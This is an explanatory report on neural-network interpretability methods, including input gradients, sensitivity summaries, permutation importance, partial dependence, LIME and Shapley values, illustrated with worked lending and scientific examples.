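# Interpreting neural networks through input sensitivity and gradient-based attribution

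## What does it mean to say that an input influenced a neural network?

A neural network turns a list of numbers into a prediction, using a rule fitted to examples during training. Input sensitivity analysis and gradient-based attribution are methods for finding which of those numbers a prediction depends on, and how strongly. They work largely from outside the network. An analyst changes an input and records how the prediction changes, or takes the derivative of the output with respect to that input. Lenders, climate scientists and ecologists use these methods, and researchers now also apply them to language models.

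Saying that an input "influenced" a neural network can mean several things. A loan officer who says that income influenced a refusal may mean that a slightly different income would have changed the score, that income accounts for most of this applicant's score, that the network would predict less accurately without income, or that a pay rise would help the applicant. For the same applicant and network, some of these claims can be true while others are false.

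### The network as a function

A neural network is a function f that takes inputs x₁ to x_d, written together as x, and returns a prediction f(x). For a lender, x₁ might be income, x₂ spending, and f(x) the predicted chance that the applicant defaults. *NeuralSens* (Pizarroso, Portela and Muñoz, 2020) describes the classic design, which arranges units called neurons in layers. Each neuron multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a nonlinear function called the activation. A common activation is max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Training adjusts the weights until the predictions fit the examples.

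A very small invented network is enough to show the problem. It has two inputs, monthly income x₁ and monthly spending x₂, both in thousands of dollars, and two neurons between input and output:

f(x) = 2 + 5 · max(0, 5 − x₁) + 2 · max(0, x₂)

The output is the chance of default in per cent. An applicant who earns 6 and spends 4 gets 2 + 0 + 8 = 10 per cent.

In a linear regression, each input has one coefficient, which is the change in the prediction when that input rises by one unit, and it is the same for every applicant. Hechtlinger (2016), in *Interpretation of Prediction Models Using the Input Gradient*, points out that networks have no such one-to-one match between parameters and inputs. Even the example network here lacks one. Income enters its neuron with a weight of −1 and the neuron feeds the output with a weight of 5, so multiplying along the path suggests that an extra thousand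 dollars lowers the risk by five points. That is right for somebody earning 3 but wrong for somebody earning 6, because the neuron is then already at zero and stays there. In a real network, each input affects the output through thousands of such paths, and which of them are active depends on all the other inputs. Early methods multiplied weights along the paths anyway. Pizarroso and colleagues object that such scores ignore the activations and the actual input values, and in this example the scores would give income the same share of the credit for every applicant.

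### Four questions, one applicant

Suppose half of the lender's past customers earn 2 and spend 2, and 21 per cent of them default. The other half earn 6 and spend 4, and 10 per cent of them default. The network predicts both rates exactly. The applicant above belongs to the better-paid group.

*Sensitivity* is how much the output changes per small change in one input. For this applicant, the sensitivity to income is zero because the network stops responding to income above 5. The sensitivity to spending is two percentage points per thousand dollars.

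*Attribution* is a score for how much each input contributed to this one prediction, measured against a reference input called a baseline. Here the baseline is the average customer, who earns 4 and spends 3, and for whom the network predicts 13 per cent. The prediction for the applicant is three points lower, because higher income took off five points and higher spending added two. Income therefore has the larger attribution, even though the prediction has no sensitivity to it. Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods*, give a mathematical example. At the point (0, 0), the function sin(x₁) + cos(x₂) equals 1, all of which comes from x₂, but only x₁ has a nonzero slope there. They also note that sensitivity is measured in units of output per unit of input and attribution in units of output, so the two numbers can't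 be compared directly.

In this report, an input's *importance* is the accuracy the model loses without it, measured over a whole dataset. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) defines one version as the average error after shuffling an input minus the average error before. Shuffling the income column among this lender's customers gives half of them the wrong group's income, which throws each of those predictions off by 15 points, so the average error rises from 0 to 7.5. Shuffling spending raises it by only 2. The guide also covers a version that retrains the model without the input. Here, retraining without income does not raise the error, because spending alone reveals which group a customer is in. Income is therefore the most important input when importance is measured by shuffling, but dispensable when it is measured by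 retraining.

*Causal effect* is what would happen in the world if somebody changed the variable. Say the applicant gets a raise of a thousand dollars a month and spends half of it. Income rises to 7, which doesn't affect the network's output, and spending rises to 4.5, which raises the predicted risk to 11 per cent. The raise makes the score worse, but it also leaves the applicant with 500 dollars a month more to spare, and we can't determine from f how that affects the actual chance of default. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (2025) makes the same distinction between advice that changes a prediction and advice that helps the applicant become qualified.

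| Question about this applicant or lender | Income | Spending |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity: points of predicted risk per extra $1,000 | 0 | +2 |
| Attribution: points relative to the average customer | −5 | +2 |
| Importance: points of error added by shuffling | 7.5 | 2 |
| Importance: points of error added by retraining without the input | 0 | 0 |
| Causal effect on the score of an extra $1,000 | +1 | +2 |

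Measures of influence can also disagree on real lending data. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, combined decision-tree models and neural networks on a public set of 32,581 loan applications. When they changed each input slightly, income moved the prediction most, by about 3.6 percentage points. But in average attribution over 100 applications, income came third, behind the size of the loan relative to income and the loan grade, an internal rating from A to G. A previous default came sixteenth of seventeen, although it had one of the largest coefficients in a logistic regression on the same data. Their explanation is that the grade already reflects an applicant's default history, so a separate entry for it adds little. This seems plausible, though it depends on how lenders set grades. A refusal letter based on the attributions would leave out a past default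 that may have helped decide the case.

### Why the network cannot settle the causal question

We can compute the first three quantities from just the network and some data. Estimating a causal effect requires knowing how the variables produce one another, and a model can predict very well without containing that knowledge. Bonvini, Mishler and Kennedy (2021), in *Comment on "Statistical Modeling"*, take the simplest case, in which the outcome causes the input. Infection causes fever, so fever predicts infection, but a pill that lowers the fever does not cure the infection. Readers who see a coefficient or importance score for fever will still be tempted to think otherwise. Bonvini and colleagues suspect, but have not checked, that people commonly read importance scores as causal.

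An input's influence is harder to judge when changing it also changes other inputs. *Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) gives the example of a lender that approves a loan when income exceeds spending by at least 1, and an applicant whose margin is 0.5. If spending stayed fixed, the applicant would need 0.5 more income. If the applicant spends half of any extra income, the increase has to be 1, so advice based only on the model's response would recommend too small an increase.

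Strobel, Azeem and Leue (2026), in *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs*, measured the effect of ignoring the links between inputs in a case study on the US food-assistance programme SNAP. Ignoring them more than doubled the median number of causes reported, and 14.9 per cent of the reported causes were spurious according to the causal diagram the researchers assumed. Their method requires such a diagram, which somebody has to draw or learn from data.

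### Kinds of explanation

A *local* explanation explains one prediction, and a *global* explanation explains the model's behaviour over a whole dataset. Sensitivities and attributions start out local, and analysts often average them to get a global explanation. Hechtlinger did this for a network that classified film reviews as positive or negative from their words. Averaged over 25,000 test reviews, the derivative was most positive for "excellent" (0.096) and most negative for "worst" (−0.160). Adding up these averages for the words in a review gave the same classification as the network on 99.6 per cent of the reviews, so the global summary lost almost nothing in that case. Averaging works less well for the lender's network, whose response to income is −5 for one group and 0 for the other, because the average of −2.5 describes neither group.

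Importance is usually global because a model's accuracy is measured over many cases. *Rule of Thumb* (2026) proposes a local method based on how predictive each input is, and presents it as the first of its kind that works on any model.

All of these are *post-hoc* explanations, which an analyst produces after training for a model that wasn't built to be readable. The alternative is an *inherently interpretable* model, whose structure a person can read. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists linear models, decision lists and rule sets as examples, and defines interpretability as the extent to which a human can predict, audit or modify a model's behaviour from its structure alone. By that definition, a model's size matters as much as its type, since the two-neuron network above is readable but a linear model with fifty thousand inputs may not be.

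A post-hoc explanation can be wrong about the model, a risk that a readable model avoids. *Faithfulness* is the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model computes. It differs from plausibility because, as Mamalakis and colleagues stress, an explanation can make physical sense to a scientist while the network is doing something else.

### Where the methods came from

Ecologists and engineers began probing small networks in the 1990s. In *Role of some environmental variables in trout abundance models using neural networks* (1996), Lek, Belaud and colleagues trained a network with eight hidden neurons on data from 232 stretches of river in the French Pyrenees. The network predicted trout density from eight variables, such as elevation, depth and water velocity. They moved one variable through twelve values across its observed range while holding the other seven at their minimum,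 lower quartile, median, upper quartile and maximum in turn. At each of the twelve values, they took the median of the five predictions. Predicted density peaked at elevations between 600 and 1,000 metres, roughly where field studies had found the best water temperatures for trout. They worried that some of the input combinations might never occur in a river.

In the same years, engineers used derivatives to find inputs they could drop. *Review and comparison of methods to study the contribution of variables* (Gevrey, Dimopoulos and Lek, 2003) compared seven methods, including partial derivatives and connection weights. *An accurate comparison of methods for quantifying variable importance* (Olden, Joy and Death, 2004) then compared methods on simulated data. Researchers in the field still called neural networks a "black box" at the time.

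Image recognition researchers then began using the derivative in the 2010s. Mamalakis and colleagues credit a 2014 paper by Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman with computing the derivative of an image classifier's output with respect to every pixel. Plotting these derivatives as an image gives a saliency map, in which the bright pixels are those the output is most sensitive to. The earlier work seems not to have spread well between fields. Hechtlinger wrote in 2016 that he could find no examples of anyone using input derivatives to interpret a model, about twenty years after ecologists had started doing so.

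The "inputs" studied in language models are sometimes inside the network. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) scores features, which are patterns of internal activity that a second network extracts, and then switches them off to check the scores. On 100 sentences, scores computed separately for each sentence were better than averaged scores at predicting which way a feature pushed the output. They were no better at ranking features by effect size once the comparison covered only features active in the sentence.

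Language models are also used to explain predictions. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* (2026) has them rank the inputs behind a borrower's predicted risk. In one case that Pratama and Tseng audited, a small language model received the attributions for a loan application and wrote a fluent paragraph that reversed the direction of three factors.

### Who wants an explanation, and which one

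Pratama and Tseng note that in most jurisdictions, an applicant who is refused a loan has some right to be told why. The lender's supervisor also wants to know whether the stated reason is the real one. These are mostly demands for attribution, but the applicant would probably prefer a causal answer. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) gives the example of an applicant who learns that income was the main factor in the refusal and credit card debt contributed nothing. This is informative but doesn't tell the applicant what to do.

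Scientists often care more about the process that generated the data than about the model. A doctor with a network that predicts disease from several biomarkers may want to know which of them are associated with the disease, or whether a costly one is worth measuring when the others are already available. Ewald and colleagues show that no single importance score can answer both questions. People do not seem to choose a method by the question they have. Ewald and colleagues cite a study in which practitioners from industry and science had to choose between explanation methods and give their reasons. Most relied on criteria such as the year of publication or whether the output matched what they already believed.

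## How do partial derivatives measure an input's influence?

The lender's network has two neurons, so we can read its sensitivities directly from the formula. In a network with thousands of neurons, we can use the chain rule to compute the *input gradient*, the list of partial derivatives of the output with respect to each input, at one data point.

### The chain rule, layer by layer

A small change in a layer's input reaches its output multiplied by the layer's weights and by the slope of the activation at the values the neurons received. Write W₁ to W_L for the weight matrices of the L layers, and D₁ to D_(L−1) for diagonal matrices that hold the activation slopes. If the last layer has no activation, the gradient is the product

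∂f/∂x = W_L · D_(L−1) · W_(L−1) · … · D₁ · W₁

Dixon and Polson (2019) use this formula in *Deep Fundamental Factor Models* to rank company characteristics by their influence on a network's predictions of stock returns. The weights are the same for every data point, but the slopes depend on the inputs, so two applicants can have different sensitivities.

Take a network with two inputs and two hidden neurons:

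f(x) = 2 · tanh(x₁ + 0.5x₂) + tanh(x₁ − x₂)

The activation tanh is an S-shaped curve between −1 and 1, with slope 1 − tanh²(z). At the point (0.5, 1), the first neuron receives 1, where the slope is 0.42, and the second receives −0.5, where the slope is 0.79. Multiplying along the paths and adding gives

∂f/∂x₁ = 2 · 0.42 · 1 + 1 · 0.79 · 1 ≈ 1.63

∂f/∂x₂ = 2 · 0.42 · 0.5 + 1 · 0.79 · (−1) ≈ −0.37

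Raising x₁ by 0.01 raises f by about 0.016, but raising it by 1 raises f by only 1.33, mostly because the first neuron's output flattens out as x₁ increases.

Starting the multiplication at the output keeps the running product a single row of numbers, so one backward pass through the network gives one output's derivatives with respect to all inputs and takes about as much computation as a prediction. A network with three outputs needs three passes. Changing the inputs one at a time would take an extra prediction for each input. Training already uses the same kind of backward pass to adjust the weights, so the software that trains a network can also compute its sensitivities, as Horel, Mison and colleagues (2018) note in *Sensitivity based Neural Networks Explanations*.

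### From one data point to a dataset

A dataset of N points gives N derivatives for each input. Write s_ij for the derivative with respect to input j at data point i. Analysts usually summarise these values in three ways:

- the mean, (1/N) Σ s_ij, which shows the average direction of the effect
- the standard deviation, which shows how much the effect varies between data points
- the root mean square, √((1/N) Σ s_ij²), which shows the strength of the effect whatever its direction

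The square of the root mean square equals the square of the mean plus the square of the standard deviation. (These squared values are also the diagonal of the average gradient outer product, a matrix that comes up later with kernel methods.)

The mean derivative alone can hide an input's influence because positive and negative values cancel. The derivative of f(x) = x² is 2x, so at the points −2, −1, 1 and 2 it is −4, −2, 2 and 4. The mean is zero, as it would be for an irrelevant input, but the root mean square is about 3.2.

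The R package NeuralSens computes all three summaries. Pizarroso and colleagues tested it on a network with ten hidden neurons, using simulated data in which the output was x₁² − 0.5x₂ plus a little noise and a third input had no effect. For x₁, the mean sensitivity was about 0 and the standard deviation about 2. For x₂, they were about −0.5 and 0, as expected for a linear effect. For the third input, the mean was −0.003 and the standard deviation 0.03.

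In this method, a large standard deviation of an input's partial derivative is taken as a sign of a nonlinear relationship, but it can also come from an interaction between inputs. In the function x₁ · x₂, the derivative with respect to x₁ is x₂, which varies from point to point even though the function is linear in x₁ when x₂ is fixed. The method also has no rule for how small the standard deviation must be to count as zero.

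Individual derivatives are often more informative than any summary of them. In a network that predicts daily electricity demand in Madrid, the sensitivity to temperature is negative in winter, when a warmer day means less heating, and positive in summer, when it means more air conditioning. The positive and negative values would partly cancel in an annual average.

The package's results on the iris data show the same problem. The network predicts which of three species a flower belongs to from the size of its petals and sepals. Versicolor petals are intermediate in size, and the flowers with the shortest petals are setosa. But the mean sensitivity of the versicolor output to petal length is −0.10, and Pizarroso and colleagues conclude from this that shorter petals make versicolor more likely. The standard deviation of 0.18 is the better guide here because it suggests that the effect changes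 sign.

### Units, percentages and categories

The output of the lender's network changes by 2 percentage points per thousand dollars of spending, or 0.002 points per dollar. An analyst who recorded income in thousands and spending in dollars would conclude that spending hardly mattered. Pizarroso and colleagues therefore advise normalising the inputs first. This usually means subtracting each input's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, which multiplies the sensitivity by that standard deviation.

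Among the lender's customers, the root mean square sensitivity is 3.5 for income and 2 for spending. Income has a standard deviation of 2 and spending has a standard deviation of 1, so the standardised sensitivities are 7.1 and 2. These standardised figures describe the response to a typical difference between customers, and they change if the lender starts attracting different customers, even if the network stays the same.

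Economists often prefer an *elasticity*, the percentage change in the output per one per cent change in the input:

elasticity = (∂f/∂x_j) · (x_j / f)

For the applicant who spends 4 and has a predicted risk of 10 per cent, the elasticity with respect to spending is 2 · 4 / 10 = 0.8. Spending one per cent more would raise the predicted risk from 10 to 10.08 per cent. Elasticities need no standardising, but they only make sense for quantities with a natural zero, which temperature in degrees Celsius lacks.

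Derivatives are harder to interpret for categorical inputs. Analysts usually code categories as columns of zeros and ones, and Horel and colleagues argue that derivatives still apply because the network treats those columns as continuous numbers. The network does treat them that way, but a customer either owns a home or doesn't. The slope at zero can differ a lot from the change in the prediction when the input goes from zero to one, so for a yes-or-no input it seems safer to compare the two predictions directly.

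### An application to credit-card default

To explain a network that predicts credit-card default, Horel and colleagues scored each input by the root mean square of its partial derivatives, rescaled so that the scores add up to 100. The data covered 30,000 customers and 23 inputs. The most recent repayment status scored highest, followed by the size of the latest payment and the credit limit.

The same three inputs came out on top in a ranking from LIME, a method that fits a small linear model around each prediction. Ranking the inputs over 25,000 customers took half a second with derivatives and six hours with LIME. A decision tree and a logistic regression trained on the same data also gave similar rankings. Their agreement suggests the ranking reflects real patterns in the data, but it's weaker evidence about what the network relies on, since a different model could rely on different inputs.

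They then kept only the inputs that made up 90 per cent of the total score, about ten of the 23, and trained a new network on those. Over 30 training runs, the average test error was 18.47 per cent, against 18.66 per cent for the original. The new network also had half as many neurons and no penalty on large weights, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dropping inputs. Still, the discarded inputs can't have added much information that the others lacked.

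### What averages hide

Dropping inputs with low average sensitivity is riskier when an input strongly affects the results for a few people. Suppose only one in a hundred of the lender's customers earned less than 5. The network's sensitivity to income would be −5 for those customers and 0 for everyone else. The mean absolute sensitivity would be 0.05 and the root mean square 0.5, both well below the constant 2 for spending. An analyst might discard income, even though it is the strongest influence on the poorest customers' scores.

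Pizarroso, Alfaya and colleagues (2025), in *Metric tools for sensitivity analysis with applications to neural networks*, address this with *alpha-curves*. For each input, they plot

A_j(α) = ( (1/N) Σ |s_ij|^α )^(1/α)

as α rises from 1 to infinity. At α = 1, this is the mean absolute sensitivity and at α = 2 the root mean square. Larger values give more weight to the most sensitive data points, and at infinity only the maximum counts. The curve never falls. A flat curve above zero suggests a linear effect, a curve at zero means that the input has no effect, and a late, steep rise means that the sensitivity is high in a small part of the data. For the lender with few poor customers, the curve for income climbs from 0.05 to 5 and crosses the flat line for spending.

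Earlier work had used α = 1 and α = 2 without much justification, which the paper provides. The justification comes from shifting one input slightly at every data point to change the outputs as much as possible. If each shift has its own limit, summing the absolute changes in output leads to α = 1, and summing their squares leads to α = 2. If the limit is on the sum of all the shifts, the outputs change most when only the most sensitive point is shifted, which leads to the maximum sensitivity. So the choice of α depends on which perturbations the analyst cares about.

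Their main demonstration is less convincing. The output is x₁² + 2x₂ + 0.1 · ∛x₃, with 50,000 random data points. The root mean square, shuffling and SHAP, which averages an input's contribution over combinations of the other inputs, all give x₃ little importance. The alpha-curve for x₃ rises steeply beyond α = 4, and Pizarroso and colleagues count this as information that the other methods missed. But the slope of a cube root is infinite at zero, and the sensitivity to x₃ exceeds the sensitivity to x₂ only when x₃ is within about 0.002 of zero, or for roughly one data point in 600. The slope is steep over such a short distance that crossing the whole interval changes the output by less than 0.03. Moving x₃ from −1 to 1 changes the output by 0.2, while the same move in x₂ changes it by 4, so the low scores from the other methods look right.

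For a network predicting California house prices from the 1990 census, longitude and latitude had the highest sensitivities. Latitude had a lower average than longitude but the highest maximum, perhaps because a short move near the coast can cross from expensive to cheaper blocks. SHAP gave location hardly any importance, and shuffling gave it a negative score, so the network predicted better with scrambled coordinates. Pizarroso and colleagues trust the alpha-curves because a map shows that prices do depend on location, but the network may not have learned that pattern. If scrambling the coordinates really improves the predictions, either the network uses location badly or the shuffling went wrong, as they also suspect.

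They also trained a network to predict the severity of Parkinson's disease from voice recordings of 42 patients. The patient's sex had the highest average sensitivity, but two measures of irregular pitch had overtaken it by the time α reached 4. They suggest that these measures may matter most for certain subtypes of the disease, a hypothesis that needs testing in a larger study.

### Interactions and ReLU networks

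An alpha-curve can rise because the response to one input is nonlinear or because that response depends on another input, and the curve alone cannot distinguish these causes. The second derivative ∂²f/∂x₁∂x₂ can, because it measures how the sensitivity to x₁ changes as x₂ changes. In the tanh network at (0.5, 1), this derivative is about −1.37, and raising x₂ by 0.1 lowers the sensitivity to x₁ from 1.63 to 1.49.

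Dixon and Polson rank pairs of inputs by these second derivatives. The number of pairs grows quickly with the number of inputs, and the 49 characteristics in their stock model form 1,176 pairs. Pizarroso Gonzalo (2023), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Techniques Based on Partial Derivatives*, applies a separate measure, the interaction invariant, to the same problem.

Second derivatives are useless for networks that use the ReLU activation, max(0, z). Its slope is either zero or one, so the network's gradient is constant within regions of the input space and jumps at their borders. Every second derivative is therefore zero inside a region, even for a function like max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), in which x₁ has no effect until x₂ is large enough. Dixon and Polson recommend smooth activations such as tanh for this reason.

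First derivatives still exist almost everywhere in a ReLU network, but they can change abruptly. In the lender's network, the output's sensitivity to income is −5 for a customer who earns 4,990 dollars a month and zero for one who earns 5,010. Both numbers are correct, but neither would be a sensible explanation to give the customer.

### Scores from the weights alone

Garson's and Olden's scores are among the early methods that multiply the weights along each path and ignore the activation slopes. Olden's score sums the signed products, while Garson's sums their absolute values and rescales the inputs' totals to sum to one. In the tanh network, the slopes that these scores ignore strongly affect each input's influence.

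| Score | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Derivative at (0.5, 1) | 1.63 | −0.37 |
| Derivative at (0, 0) | 3 | 0 |
| Olden's score | 3 | 0 |
| Garson's score | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Olden's score matches the derivative at (0, 0) because both slopes equal one there. Elsewhere it can differ greatly from the derivative, and x₂ would appear irrelevant under this score. Weight-based scores can also differ between networks that compute the same function. The function f(x) = x can be written as max(0, x) − max(0, −x), with an Olden score of 2. For any x above −100, it also equals max(0, x + 100) − 100, with a score of 1. The derivative is 1 in both cases (setting aside x = 0 in the first, where both max terms have a kink).

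Simulation studies have produced conflicting results about which score is best. Olden and colleagues simulated data in which each variable's true importance was known, and found that their own score recovered it best and Garson's did worst. Dixon and Polson trained a network on ten inputs with true coefficients from 1 to 10, and report that only the derivatives ranked the inputs as a linear regression would. In the NeuralSens paper, Pizarroso and colleagues trained 50 networks from different random starting weights at each of three network sizes. Once the networks had enough neurons to predict well, their sensitivities barely differed, whereas Olden's score depends heavily on the network's size and starting weights. In each study, the method that did best was the one its authors were proposing. The chain rule provides a stronger argument for derivatives than any of these studies, because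 the product of weights equals the derivative only when every slope is one.

Pizarroso and colleagues also claim that derivatives will be the same for any network that predicts accurately enough. They tested this with independent inputs, but it can fail when inputs are correlated. The lender can tell which group a customer is in from income alone, so the formula 26.5 − 2.75x₁ predicts both default rates exactly, as the original network does. The formula's sensitivity to spending is zero, while the original network's is 2.

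### Testing whether an input matters at all

Almost every input to a trained network has a nonzero sensitivity, because training also picks up chance patterns. The useless input in the NeuralSens example had a root mean square sensitivity of 0.03. A significance test estimates how large such a sensitivity could get by chance.

The hypothesis under test concerns the true relationship f₀ between the inputs and the average outcome, which the network only approximates. It states that input j has no effect anywhere:

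H₀: E[(∂f₀/∂x_j)²] = 0

The slopes are squared because positive and negative slopes could otherwise cancel, making an input with a U-shaped effect look irrelevant. The test statistic is the same average computed from the trained network, (1/N) Σ s_ij². If it is larger than chance would plausibly produce, the analyst rejects the hypothesis and concludes that the input matters.

The hard part of testing whether an input matters is working out what values the test statistic would take by chance. White and Racine (2001), in *Statistical Inference, the Bootstrap, and Neural-Network Modeling*, estimated this by resampling, which recomputes the statistic on many artificial datasets drawn from the original one. Their tests, which apply to single inputs and groups of inputs, had reasonable error rates in a small simulation. They then used the tests to look for predictable patterns in exchange rates.

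Resampling is slow for large networks. *Significance Tests for Neural Networks* (Horel and Giesecke, 2019) instead derives the test statistic's distribution mathematically, for networks with one hidden layer whose number of neurons grows with the amount of data. If an input is irrelevant, its statistic shrinks towards zero as the number of data points n increases. The statistic's distribution approaches a fixed mixture of chi-square distributions when the statistic is multiplied by (n / log n)^((d+1)/(2d+1)), where d is the number of inputs. The analyst trains the network once and compares each input's statistic with a threshold from that mixture.

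They tested this on simulated data with eight inputs, of which the last had no effect:

Y = 8 + x₁² + x₂x₃ + cos(x₄) + exp(x₅x₆) + 0.1x₇ + noise

The experiment used 250 generated datasets of 100,000 points each. The test detected all seven inputs that affect the output in every dataset. A standard test in a linear regression always detected x₇ but detected each of the other six in only 5 to 10 per cent of the datasets, because their effects have no overall slope.

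The results for the useless input depended on how Horel and Giesecke computed the significance threshold. The test should have found this input significant in 5 per cent of the datasets. With a threshold from a truncated infinite series, it did so in 35 per cent, which would make it unreliable. With a threshold based on 500 randomly generated networks, it never did, and in a variant with correlated inputs it did so in 0.4 per cent. Because these rates are below 5 per cent, the second version is cautious and could miss weak effects, although Horel and Giesecke call it perfect. It missed none here, perhaps because the simulated noise was tiny. Even the weakest real input had a statistic of 0.01, compared with 0.000004 for the useless one.

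They then applied the second version to 76,247 house sales in Merced County, California, with 68 inputs. All but four were significant. With that much data, even a very small effect can be significant, so the size of the statistic is more useful than whether it passes the test. The previous sale price scored highest at 1.64, followed by the area of the land and the month of sale. The floor area of the house came tenth, at 0.06. Buyers likely care about space, but the previous price and the tax assessments probably already reflect the size of the house, so a separate measure of it added little to the network's predictions.

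## What does changing the inputs show that derivatives miss?

The applicant who earns 6 and spends 4 has a predicted default risk of 10 per cent, and the derivative with respect to income is zero. But if the applicant's income fell to 4, the predicted risk would rise to 15 per cent. A derivative describes the response to very small changes, so it can't detect a threshold a thousand dollars away. To find the threshold, an analyst has to change an input by a finite amount (a *perturbation*) and run the network again.

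Perturbation methods need only the model's predictions, so they also work for models without useful derivatives, such as decision trees. Their main drawback is the number of extra predictions they require.

### Shifting and masking single inputs

To measure a one-at-a-time shift, analysts move one input by a fixed step, hold the others constant and divide the change in the prediction by the step. Doing this for all d inputs takes d + 1 model calls per data point. The Morris method repeats the process from R random starting points, which takes R(d + 1) calls. Analysts interpret the mean and standard deviation of these effects as they do for derivatives. However, Kucherenko and Iooss (2014) warn in *Derivative based global sensitivity measures* that the steps are usually large, so the method misses patterns finer than the step.

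*Occlusion* replaces an input with a reference value, for example by covering a patch of an image with grey. It also takes d + 1 calls, where d is the number of inputs or patches. For the applicant, with the average customer as the reference, it gives the attributions of −5 and +2 calculated earlier.

Occlusion can miss inputs that can substitute for each other. Suppose the output is max(x₁, x₂), both inputs are 1 and the reference value is 0. Hiding either input alone leaves the output at 1, so both get a score of zero, even though hiding both reduces the output to 0.

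### Averages over a dataset

*Permutation importance* is the rise in average error after shuffling one input's column, as in the earlier lending example. Computing it for all d inputs takes N(d + 1) model calls for N data points, or more if the analyst repeats the shuffling. In *Please Stop Permuting Features*, Hooker and Mentch (2019) trace the method to a 2001 paper by Leo Breiman on random forests, which average many decision trees.

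*Partial dependence* shows the shape of an input's effect. The analyst sets the input to the same value v for everybody, averages the predictions, and repeats this for a grid of values:

PD_j(v) = (1/N) Σ f(x_i with input j set to v)

A grid of K values takes K · N calls per input. For the lender, the curve for income is 8 + 5 · max(0, 5 − v), which falls from 23 per cent at an income of 2 to 8 per cent at 5 and then stays flat. An individual conditional expectation plot draws a separate curve for each customer, which shows opposite responses that would cancel in the average.

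The network predicts 21 per cent for the real customers who earn 2, but the partial dependence is 23 per cent because half of the averaged predictions are for people who earn 2 and spend 4. The lender has no such customers. Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, proposes *accumulated local effects* to avoid most of these combinations:

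1. Divide the input's range into intervals with roughly equal numbers of data points.
2. For each data point, set the input to the upper and then the lower edge of its interval, leave the other inputs alone, and subtract the second prediction from the first.
3. Average these differences within each interval.
4. Add up the averages from the lowest interval to the highest, and shift the curve so that its mean is zero.

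This takes 2N calls per input, however many intervals there are. Partial dependence with 50 grid values takes 25 times as many.

### LIME's linear fit

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, describe how LIME builds a linear model around a prediction. The analyst divides the input into parts that can be present or absent, such as the words of a text or patches of an image. LIME hides various subsets of these parts and runs the network on each masked version. It then fits a linear regression to the predictions, giving more weight to versions that resemble the original and usually adding a penalty that keeps the model small. Each part's coefficient is its attribution. The network runs once per masked version, and the analyst chooses how many versions to use.

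Lundberg and Lee object that LIME's weights and penalty are rules of thumb, and that the fitted model need not match the prediction it is supposed to explain. One example of such a mismatch is the function max(z₁, z₂), where each z is 1 if its input is present and 0 if it is absent. With equal weights on all four combinations of inputs, the best linear fit is 0.25 + 0.5z₁ + 0.5z₂. When both inputs are present, the fit gives 1.25, but the true output is 1.

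### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a group's earnings among its members. To apply them to a network, we reveal the inputs one at a time, record how much each one changes the prediction, and average over all orderings. In the max example, whichever input comes first raises the output from 0 to 1, and the other adds nothing. Each comes first in half of the orderings, so each gets 0.5.

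Write v(S) for the prediction when only the inputs in the set S are present. The Shapley value of input j is

φ_j = Σ_S [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S and j) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every set S of the other inputs, and the fraction is the share of orderings in which exactly those inputs come before j. The values add up to the prediction minus the value of v when no inputs are present. Lundberg and Lee prove that these are the only additive attributions that have this property, give absent inputs zero, and never lower an input's score when its contribution grows.

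An exact calculation needs v for all 2^d sets, which is more than a million for 20 inputs, and each v may itself be an average over many cases. KernelSHAP reduces the cost by sampling sets and fitting a weighted linear regression, as LIME does. A set with k inputs present gets the weight

(d − 1) / [ C(d, k) · k · (d − k) ]

where C(d, k) is the number of sets of that size. The word "kernel" refers to this weighting scheme and has nothing to do with the kernel methods discussed later. The empty and full sets get infinite weight, which forces the attributions to add up. According to *Improving the Weighting Strategy in KernelSHAP* (2024), earlier experiments found no noticeable bias even with a modest number of sampled sets.

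Most networks need a value for every input, so the analyst has to decide what "absent" means. The *interventional* version draws absent inputs from the dataset without regard to the ones that are present. The *conditional* version draws them only from cases that match the present inputs. For the applicant, the two give:

| | Nothing present | Income only | Spending only | Both | Shapley value of income | Shapley value of spending |
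|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 15.5 | 8 | 17.5 | 10 | −7.5 | +2 |
| Conditional | 15.5 | 10 | 10 | 10 | −2.75 | −2.75 |

(Income's −7.5 differs from the earlier −5 because the comparison is now with the average prediction, not with the prediction for an average customer.)

The interventional value for spending is positive because higher spending raises the risk in the network's formula. The conditional value is negative because, among the lender's customers, spending 4 indicates that a customer belongs to the better-paid group. The conditional values would be the same for the earlier formula 26.5 − 2.75x₁, which does not include spending. Sarpong and Commey note that the interventional and conditional values agree only when the inputs are independent.

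Researchers disagree about which version is right. Lundberg and Lee define their SHAP values with conditional averages but approximate them by assuming independent inputs, which gives the interventional version. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that the approximation is the better definition and that it is a mistake to "improve" it with conditional averages. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) finds serious problems with both. Conditional values require a model of how the inputs are related and can credit an input that the network doesn't use, while interventional values require predictions for unrealistic cases. The interventional version seems right for studying what the network computes, and the conditional version for studying what an input reveals about the prediction.

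### Shares of the variance

Sobol indices divide the variance of the predictions among the inputs, assuming that the inputs vary independently. The *first-order index* is the share that an input explains alone, and the *total index* also includes its interactions:

S_j = Var( E[f | x_j] ) / Var(f)

T_j = E[ Var(f | all inputs except x_j) ] / Var(f)

If f = x₁ · x₂ and each input is −1 or 1 with equal probability, both first-order indices are 0 and both total indices are 1, because neither input helps predict the output without the other.

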